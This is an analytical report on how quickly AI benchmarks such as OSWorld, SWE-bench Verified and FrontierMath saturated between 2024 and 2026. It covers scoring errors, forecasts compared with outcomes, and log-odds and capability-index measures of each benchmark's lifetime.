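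Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors, but an agent could still score above 90%, because some of these errors make a task easier, as in the zoom example. Wrong verdicts probably account for only part of the remaining failures. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 failures on five computer-use benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. At that rate, correcting the verdicts would raise Claude Fable 5's score by about two points. The share of wrong verdicts could be higher for a model this strong, because it has fewer real failures.

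XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

### How much of the test needs a screen

Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks entirely by typing commands in a terminal, without clicking through menus and windows. One reviewer went through every task, and a second checked a sample. In one of these terminal tasks, the user's word processor has frozen and the user wants to close it from the command line.

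In another 30% of tasks, a model could replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can find the file and edit it with a few lines of code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-handling packages even though its scaffold had no tool for running code.

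This makes the 2025 scores hard to interpret. CoACT-1, which led in August, could run code directly and scored 17 points more than the best general model, which worked through the screen. A system that solved every task in these two groups and no others would have scored 45%, slightly more than that general model.

Scripts cannot explain the 2026 scores, however. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed all the tasks in the two groups, it must have passed about three-quarters of the others to reach 86%. The official leaderboard also lists it as having no separate channel for code, although a model can still open a terminal with the mouse and type commands. Models have clearly become much better at using graphical programs, but OSWorld does not measure that skill separately.

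OSWorld also measures how well a model infers what the user meant. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear, since it could refer to the text or to the box around it. A model able to do both can still fail by choosing the wrong one. About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

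The scripts check only the final state, so they give no partial credit and don't show where an attempt went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. Final-state checks may therefore miss some mistakes that the model later corrects, but a model might also miss a subgoal because it took a valid shortcut.

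### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The best score when it was published was 38%. In July, when the record was 45.2%, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) cited the gap as evidence that progress was slower than the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August.

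The official record was 60.8% at the end of August, and Agent S3 passed the 65% target on 4 October with 69.9%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) therefore described the forecast as nearly right and about a month late. That is the most favourable reading, since Agent S3 was a composite agent that chose among ten attempts. The first general model above 65% was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 66.3% in late November.

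The forecast was also about the original tasks, while all these later scores are on OSWorld-Verified. The repairs alone seem to have added at least eight points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, so the target might have taken longer to reach on the original. One reader of the July article expected scores on the original to level off at around 70%, because its checks relied on websites that kept changing. OSWorld-Verified came out two weeks later, before anyone could test that prediction.

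The scenario's next OSWorld forecast was 80% for a publicly available model by April 2026. Holo3, a specialised model, reached 80.4% on the official leaderboard that month.

Coding progress fell further behind the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the group's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 with an actual best of 74.5%. It estimates that progress across all the group's numerical forecasts was about 65% as fast as predicted.

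A survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom expected rapid progress in AI, shows the same difference between the two benchmarks. They underestimated progress on OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025 as 60% on OSWorld and 88% on SWE-bench Verified. The actual scores were 72.6% and 80.9%. The OSWorld score is Agent S3's, but the best general model also beat the forecast, with 66.3%.

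## FrontierMath scores, 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI built FrontierMath because older mathematics tests had become too easy for models. In November 2024 the best models scored above 90% on two of those tests, GSM8K and MATH, but below 2% on FrontierMath.

### How the problems work

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the first set of problems. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have read its solution. A program had to be able to check the answer, which could be a whole number or another exact object, such as a matrix or a formula. The answer also had to be large or complicated enough that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing it.

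One public sample problem is to find a particular polynomial p of degree 19 and compute its value at x = 19. The equation p(x) = p(y) describes a curve that always includes the line x = y, and for most polynomials the rest of the curve is a single piece. Here the curve must split into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. This rules out p(x) = x¹⁹, whose curve consists of 19 lines once complex numbers are allowed. Further conditions, such as a leading coefficient of 1 and a linear coefficient of −19, narrow the choice to one polynomial.

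The solution is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, from the family that expresses cos(nθ) in terms of cos θ. Its curve consists of one line and nine ellipses. Its value at 19 is the last term of a short recurrence:

D₀ = 2, D₁ = 19, Dₙ = 19Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ₋₂

D₁₉ = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179

Nobody would guess this 25-digit number by luck, but a solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials behave this way can compute it without proving that no other polynomial qualifies. The program checks only the final number, so it accepts a correct answer whether the solver proved it or relied on a hunch.

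Models submit a short Python function that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, each attempt has had a limit of a million tokens since November 2025, ten times the previous limit.

The problems come in four tiers, which the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions of early doctoral research. Epoch AI added Tier 4 on 11 July 2025. Its problem writers were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

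The first version of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and it calculates scores on the remaining 290 and 48. Each Tier 4 problem is therefore worth about two percentage points of the Tier 4 score.

### Tiers 1–3, from under 2% to 50%

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI tested six models on it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although all six could run code and had ample time.

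Six weeks later OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI measured about 10%. OpenAI also reported a higher score than Epoch AI for the smaller o3-mini, 32% compared with 11%.

Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or let the models compute for longer. It might also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

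The choice of problems explains at most part of the gap. If o3 had solved 45 of the original 180 problems (25%) and failed all 110 additional ones, it would still have scored 16% on the larger set, above the measured 10%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 20%, compared with the measured 11%. Most of the gap probably came from how OpenAI ran the models, or from differences between its internal versions and the released ones.

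The discrepancy affects how quickly scores appear to have risen. If OpenAI's 25% is combined with Epoch AI's later results, scores appear to jump in December 2024 and then barely change for ten months. Epoch AI's own results rise more steadily, from under 2% to about 10% in spring 2025 and 29% by October.

GPT-5 scored 25% with the old token limit and 29% with the larger one, although it had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems under the old limit. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38%. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

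The best FrontierMath score rose from below 2% to 50% in 16 months, a little over 0.24 log-odds a month. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified rose by less than 0.2 log-odds a month during their last year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI enlarged FrontierMath's problem set and rewrote its testing code after the launch.

### Tier 4, from 3 problems to 18

量子位 puts the best Tier 4 score at launch at about 5%. AI World lists o4-mini at 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. The table shows each record on the first version and the total number of problems that any model had solved in any attempt by then.

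| Date | Model | Solved in one run | Score | Ever solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 13% | 9 |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 19% | 13 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 31% | 17 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 38% | 20 |

With so few problems, small differences in score mean little. GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem in October. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. Each run solved six problems, but not the same six, and together they solved eight.

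The log-odds of the record score on Tier 4 rose by about 0.27 a month between July 2025 and March 2026. The rate would be 0.33 if o4-mini had solved two problems instead of three. The Tier 4 record therefore rose at least as fast as the records on the easier tiers, even though Tier 4 problems are much harder.

The last two columns help distinguish solving problems that no model had solved before from solving previously solved problems more reliably. GPT-5.2 Pro improved in both ways. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved 11 of the 13 problems that some model had already solved, and four new ones. GPT-5.4 Pro raised the record from 15 problems to 18, but only one of its 18 was new, so most of the gain between January and March was in reliability.

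For its one new solution, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work and still earn the point. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. The rules allow models to look up papers.

Other authors who read the models' solutions had mixed opinions. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems in combinatorics, found two solutions valid but said both relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The number theorist Ken Ono mostly liked another solution but found its written explanation lacking in rigour. After the topologist Joel Hass saw a correct answer to his problem, he proposed a harder version, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved.

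Shortcuts don't always work. The researcher who wrote one problem that was still unsolved in January thought that models failed it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had met the problem in his own research, where attempting the proof had shown him that the truth was more subtle. Checking only the answer to a problem like this is a fair test of careful reasoning, because careless reasoning gives the wrong number, unlike in the polynomial problem above, where it gives the right one.

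### The break at version 2

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a second version after a review found errors in 42% of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 for scoring, excluding the two public samples. In Tiers 1–3 it corrected 123 and removed five, leaving 285.

Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. The best published Tier 4 score was 38% in March and had passed 80% by the summer, and part of that jump came from the corrections. They could have raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score to 73% at most. The model solved 18 problems on the first version, and it would have had 30 out of 41 if none of those 18 was among the seven that Epoch AI removed and it had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems.

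GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new version, so the corrections can't account for the whole jump, even on these generous assumptions. On the same assumptions, they could account for the whole rise on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 correct answers plus all 123 corrected problems would make 94%, about the best score on those tiers in September 2026. A model that had just scored 50% would be unlikely to solve every corrected problem, but the old and new scores alone don't show how much of the rise was real.

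The Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, are:

| Model | Solved, of 41 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 73.2% |

量子位 lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%, a difference of one problem. Claude Opus 5 comes last here, although it had the highest score on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

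At the end of September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, which holds the 100% score that Epoch AI lists for Tier 4. It solved one more problem than GPT-6 Astra but ranks one point below Astra on a combined index of many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The Tier 4 score therefore doesn't show that Sol is better at mathematics.

A perfect score on 41 problems could also be partly luck, since a model that solved 94% of such problems on average would get all 41 right about 8% of the time. This may help explain why the hardest tier has a higher top score than the easier ones. Another possible reason is that some of the problems left in Tiers 1–3 are still ambiguous or wrong.

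OpenAI and Epoch AI both describe Tier 4 as saturated, but its saturation index is only 0.27 when calculated for GPT-6.1 Sol and the best four models in the table, which span 17 points from first to fifth. Tier 4 scores still separate the best models from those of a few months earlier, but they don't separate the top two, and a better model would have no room to score higher.

### Every Tier 4 problem solved at least once

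Before any single model had scored 100%, Epoch AI announced that models had collectively solved every problem in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps a running total across all models and attempts, counting a problem as solved after one correct answer. By 12 September 2026 one problem was left, and GPT-6 Astra solved it.

Astra itself scored 97.6% because it missed a problem that another attempt had already solved. In principle, every problem on a test can be solved at least once long before any model can reliably solve them all. On Tier 4, the perfect run followed within weeks. On the first version, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt had also stayed close to the best single score. In March the two figures were 42% and 38%.

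The milestone covers only the problems that remained after the revision. In March, models had solved 20 of the original 48, so at least 21 of the remaining 41 were first solved in the following six months. Some of these may have become solvable only after Epoch AI corrected them.

The last problem was also Pantone's. He told 量子位 that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own. One author's opinion of one solution is limited evidence, but he had also noticed the shortcuts in the earlier solutions.

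All the Tier 4 problems had solutions known at least to the people who wrote them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 problems that nobody had solved.

### The estimated limit of 70%

In October 2025, when the best single run on Tiers 1–3 had solved 29% of the problems, Epoch AI tried to find out how many were within reach of existing models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) uses pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Earlier work had suggested that pass@N rises by a constant amount each time N doubles, which would mean that a model could eventually solve every problem given enough attempts.

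Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all 290 problems 32 times. The gains from extra attempts shrank:

| Attempts (N) | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the doubling before. If that trend continued, another doubling would add about half a point and later ones nothing, so GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

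Epoch AI then pooled these attempts with its other records, for a total of 127 runs that together had solved 165 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other model had solved. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with a web search tool, which solved 14 problems that no other system had.

To estimate a limit, Epoch AI started from 57% and added seven points for problems that further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might solve. It added another six for all the other models, assuming that further runs of them would add as much as further runs of ChatGPT Agent. It also assumed that none of these gains would overlap. The result was 70%, which Epoch AI considered a generous upper estimate and partly guesswork.

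Repeated attempts are informative only if lucky guesses are very rare. If each attempt had a 1% chance of guessing the answer, the maximum permitted, 127 attempts would produce at least one correct guess on about 72% of the problems. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, like the 25-digit number above, so luck should have contributed almost nothing.

By September 2026 the best score on Tiers 1–3 was about 94%. The estimate was about the models of October 2025, which may well have been unable to score much higher, but it was a poor guide to how well the next year's models would do, for two reasons.

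A model's chance of solving a problem can change much faster than its skill. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. A study with 32 or even 132 attempts would probably record it as unsolved. A later model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve the same problem in about one attempt out of three. A moderate improvement may therefore be enough to solve problems that look out of reach, but more attempts by the old model won't reveal which problems those are.

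The other reason is the faulty problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, but its revision corrected or removed 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1–3. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong every time, and the pass@N curve flattens just as it would for a problem that is too hard. In October, 125 of the private problems had no recorded solution. The unsolved problems are unlikely to match the faulty ones closely, since models could have solved some problems despite an error in them, but errors probably made the limit look lower than it was.

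The study proposed interpreting future gains by checking whether they came from the 57% of problems that models had already solved or from the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in March 2026 was below that 57%, so better reliability alone could have produced it. Better reliability alone could not have produced the 94% unless the corrections had made a very large number of problems solvable.

### Forecasts of how long it would last

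Epoch AI forecast a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. In its October study, it considered this plausible because models had already solved nearly 70% of the problems at least once. The highest published score in March was 50%. Version 2 of the benchmark replaced the problems 18 days before the forecast period ended, so the forecast cannot be tested cleanly.

Mathematicians expected the hardest problems to last much longer. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, reviewed some of the research-level problems before the 2024 launch. He thought that solving them without an expert in the field would, in the near term, take someone like a graduate student working with an AI model and algebra software. He predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years."

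Tao was commenting on the first set, whose hardest problems were in Tier 3. The 94% score covers Tiers 1–3 together, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining failures are in Tier 3. The Tier 4 results are stronger evidence, since those problems are harder than the ones he saw. Models had solved all of them by September 2026, 22 months after the launch, which is less than most people would mean by "several years". The forecast still looked reasonable 11 months after the launch, when the best model failed 71% of the problems in Tiers 1–3.

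Forecasts with longer timelines were further off. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, expected models to solve some problems within five or ten years and thought others might take 50. Epoch AI wrote beside its public Tier 4 samples that models might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades. Fourteen months after Epoch AI released the tier, models had solved all the problems that remained after its revision.

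## Comparing their lifetimes with those of static question sets

The agentic and research-level tests did not clearly outlast the earlier static question sets. The best models took 39 months from release to reach 90% on MMLU, and up to 44 on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They took 20 months on SWE-bench Verified, 27 on OSWorld, and at most 22 on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. These times are a poor basis for comparing the tests, however, because top scores started near 50% on some and near zero on others, and models improved much faster after 2024 than before.

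### The lifetime table

The table counts months from each test's release. "By 27" means the best score passed the mark in month 27 or earlier. The log-odds rate covers the period from the release score to the first score found of at least 90%, or to the latest score if none is that high. For FrontierMath, the period ends in March 2026, before Epoch AI corrected the problems.

| Test | Released | Best score at release | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Log-odds rate per month |
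|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 15 | 39 | 0.06 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | 15 | by 44 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | 0 | 17 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | by 10 | by 27 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | by 22 | over 22 | 0.16 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 15 | 27 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | by 4 | 20 | 0.17 |
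| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | 16 | by 22 | 0.24 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6% | 9 to 14 | by 14 | 0.27 |

Akhtar and colleagues give release scores of 6.9% on MATH, by GPT-2, and 38.8% on GPQA Diamond, by GPT-4. Epoch AI lists later GPQA Diamond scores of 60% for o1-mini in September 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Google DeepMind reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 92% in March 2023.

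The developers reported the other early scores themselves. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, DeepMind's Gopher 60% and Google's Gemini Ultra 90.0%. Gemini Ultra's score used 32 sampled answers to each question. OpenAI reached 55% on GSM8K with a version of GPT-3 trained on problems like those in the test, and Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many academic fields. The best score in its launch paper was 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

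Among the tests released between late 2023 and early 2025, excluding FrontierMath, the two static sets (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) have rates of 0.12 and 0.16, and the two agentic tests have rates of 0.16 and 0.17. Scores on FrontierMath rose faster than on any other test in the table. If the scores on its corrected problems counted too, its rates would be 0.30 for Tiers 1–3 and 0.46 for Tier 4.

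### How far the answer depends on the threshold

At a 50% threshold, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 lasted longest, at 16 months, though MMLU, MATH and OSWorld lasted only a month less. At a 90% threshold, FrontierMath lasted much less time than MMLU and MATH. MMLU scores took two years to rise from Gopher's 60% to 90%, while FrontierMath scores rose from 50% to about 94% in six months at most, partly because of the corrections. In March 2026, this comparison would have shown FrontierMath to be at least as durable as the old question sets, but by September it would have shown the opposite.

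OSWorld's lifetime also depends on which systems are counted. A composite agent passed 90% in month 27, but no general model had done so by month 28, when the best was at 86.1%. Counting only general models lowers the rate from 0.16 to 0.14. The first general model passed the human baseline of about 72% in month 22, but SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath have no comparable human score, so we can't use human baselines as the threshold for ranking the tests against each other.

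In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks up to August 2025. At least one model had reached their threshold of 80% on 27 of the benchmarks. Most of those 27 tested mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense, and few tested coding or tool use.

The 25 unsolved benchmarks were also very young, which may be why agentic tests appear to last longer. Fifteen dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two, both from before 2023, tested video understanding. Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of the 25 within one or two years. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and both parts of FrontierMath were all below 80% in August 2025, and all had passed 80% by September 2026.

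### Low starts, fast years and changed tests

A test that starts at 12% has further to go than one that starts at 33%. If each test had started at 33% and kept its own log-odds rate, scores would have reached 90% in 17 months on SWE-bench Verified, 19 on OSWorld, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 24 on GPQA Diamond. OSWorld actually lasted seven months longer than SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it started lower.

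GPQA Diamond looks slow in this comparison partly because its questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Rescaling so that guessing scores zero lowers GPT-4's score from 39% to 18% and raises GPQA Diamond's rate from 0.12 to 0.15. The same adjustment raises MMLU's rate only to 0.08.

The years in which the benchmarks were in use affect this comparison more than guessing does. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Models passed 90% on MMLU and GSM8K before the change. Progress at the top was also unusually slow during the last part of that climb, when GPT-4 led Epoch AI's overall ranking for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has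 led for as long.

Comparing tests over the same months is therefore fairer. Between September 2024 and February 2026, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 0.14 log-odds a month. SWE-bench Verified's rate from its release to February 2026 was 0.12, and OSWorld's was 0.13. The end date makes progress on the agentic tests look somewhat slower, because Claude Mythos Preview's jump on SWE-bench Verified came two months later and raised that test's rate to 0.17. With either end date, scores on the agentic tests did not rise noticeably more slowly than scores on a multiple-choice test did for the same generation of models.

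Revisions to the benchmarks also complicate the comparison. OSWorld's rate of 0.16 a month combines scores on the original and repaired tasks, but this makes little difference, because general models improved by 0.17 a month on the repaired version alone. Counting from the original set of October 2023 extends SWE-bench's lifetime from 20 months to 30. The longer figure is arguably the fairer measure of how long the idea behind the test lasted, although faulty tasks held down some of the early scores.

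The rate for Humanity's Last Exam is probably too high for a static set, because the model that scored 74.2% used tools and the one tested at launch did not. A model with tools can look things up and run calculations before it answers, which can make a question set more like an agentic test. GPQA Diamond is therefore the cleaner comparison, and its rate is a little lower than those of the agentic tests.

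### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a clock

Another way to account for fast and slow years is to measure a benchmark's lifetime by how much models improved during it. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes this possible by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores to the S-shaped formula described earlier. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if enough other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

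Epoch AI's *Methodology* page for the index sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The calculation uses no release dates, so it does not assume the steady rise it finds in the best models' scores over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the same linear rise with an earlier version of the method, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of capability it can measure. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The time this takes is the width divided by the speed of progress:

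lifetime = (index points the test spans) / (index points gained per year)

According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, scores on WeirdML would rise from 20% to 80% in 28 months, compared with 52 months at the earlier rate. The same rise on ARC-AGI would take 11 months instead of 20.

The same reasoning gives a rough width for each test in the lifetime table. The first column below shows the total points the best models gained over the period that the test's log-odds rate covers. The second scales this gain to a rise in score from 10% to 90%. The MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores are again adjusted for guessing.

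| Test | Index points gained over the period | Width from 10% to 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26 | 39 |
| MATH | 33 | 31 |
| GSM8K | 11 | 22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31 | 34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 35 |
| OSWorld | 34 | 35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 32 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 20 | 23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 10 | 20 |

SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld are in the middle of the static sets in width. MMLU is only slightly wider, though its log-odds rate was about a third of theirs, so it lasted longer mostly because progress was slow in those years.

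These widths are rough, as a direct check for GSM8K shows. In Epoch AI's data, LLaMA-7B has an index of 96 and scores 11%, while GPT-4 has an index of 126 and scores 92%. That implies a width of 29 points, a third more than the estimate in the table. The speed of 8 points a year is least certain for MMLU and MATH, because Epoch AI's data begin in December 2021 and are weak before 2023.

FrontierMath is narrower than most of the others, which is surprising for a test whose first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to research problems. If the problems varied as much in difficulty for models as they do for people, scores should have risen slowly. The tiers may be a poor guide to what is hard for models. Reviewing its forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the tiers don't cleanly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because of shortcuts like those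 described earlier.

The index was a poor predictor of when Tier 4 would saturate. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses Epoch AI's public code to convert scores into index values. A Tier 4 score of 50% corresponds to about 162 points and 95% to about 176, give or take four. But GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% with an index of 166, ten points below the value for 95%. At the recent rate of progress, the index takes about eight months to rise that much.

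*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a reason to expect errors in this direction. When nearly all scores on a new test are low, the data cover only the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, so the method tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's corrections also made some Tier 4 problems solvable.

A single index also hides differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 for software engineering, although its overall index is two points below Astra's. SWE-bench Verified is one of the tests on which the general index predicts scores badly. In the earlier version of the method, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on that test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. The index is also calculated partly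 from scores on these same tests, so it isn't an independent measure for timing their saturation.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

Nine tests are too few to show which features make a benchmark last. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks, most of them drawn from 61 reports by major AI developers. They kept those used in at least five reports and later added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, number of questions, answer format, language and known faults.

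The saturation index measures how closely a benchmark's top five scores bunch together. It was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 rated very high. The 29 include benchmarks on which progress had stalled before scores neared the maximum. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to prevent leaks, has an index of 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, has an index of 0.92 and top scores of 98% to 99%, so it is saturated in the ordinary sense. Humanity's Last Exam, with an index of 0.22, still separated the leading models well.

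Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is small, and the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. The association with age was clearer when Akhtar and colleagues included all the properties in one regression.

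The effect of size is harder to interpret, because the number of questions is part of the index's formula. If the best model on a test scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is 0.85 for a test with 198 questions, as in GPQA Diamond, which counts as high saturation. With 14,000 questions, about as many as in MMLU, the same scores give 0.26, which counts as low. A larger test measures small differences more precisely, so the relationship between size and saturation is partly real. But adding questions of the same kind would not make models take longer to reach the point where they can answer nearly all of them.

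Several popular safeguards made no reliable difference:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more often saturated, but 16 months older on average |

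The result on answer format is the most relevant to agentic tests, because it suggests that replacing multiple choice with open-ended work does not by itself make a benchmark last longer. The result on hidden questions is weak, because four private benchmarks are too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect, so it is not a good reason to stop keeping test questions secret.

Expert-written benchmarks were somewhat less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after years of use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were saturated more often but were also older. FrontierMath relies on expert authors as much as almost any test, but by autumn 2026 its scores had risen faster than those of any other test in the lifetime table. Expert authorship probably helps mainly because experts can write harder questions.

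The study provides little evidence about agentic tests in particular. It covers only text-based benchmarks, which excludes OSWorld, and includes just a handful of agentic ones, such as SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. It also uses a single snapshot of each leaderboard, so it can show that older benchmarks are more often saturated, but not how many months each one took to saturate or whether scores rise faster on one type than another. Akhtar and colleagues name data over continuous time as the next step.

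### Do scores really follow an S-shaped curve?

The log-odds rate and the Epoch index both assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve. Krakauer tested this on record scores for five static benchmarks, using results from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the symmetrical logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, which rises early and flattens out slowly. Krakauer then ranked the fits by AIC, a statistic that is lower when a curve fits the data more closely and higher when it has more parameters, so a lower value is better.

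| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

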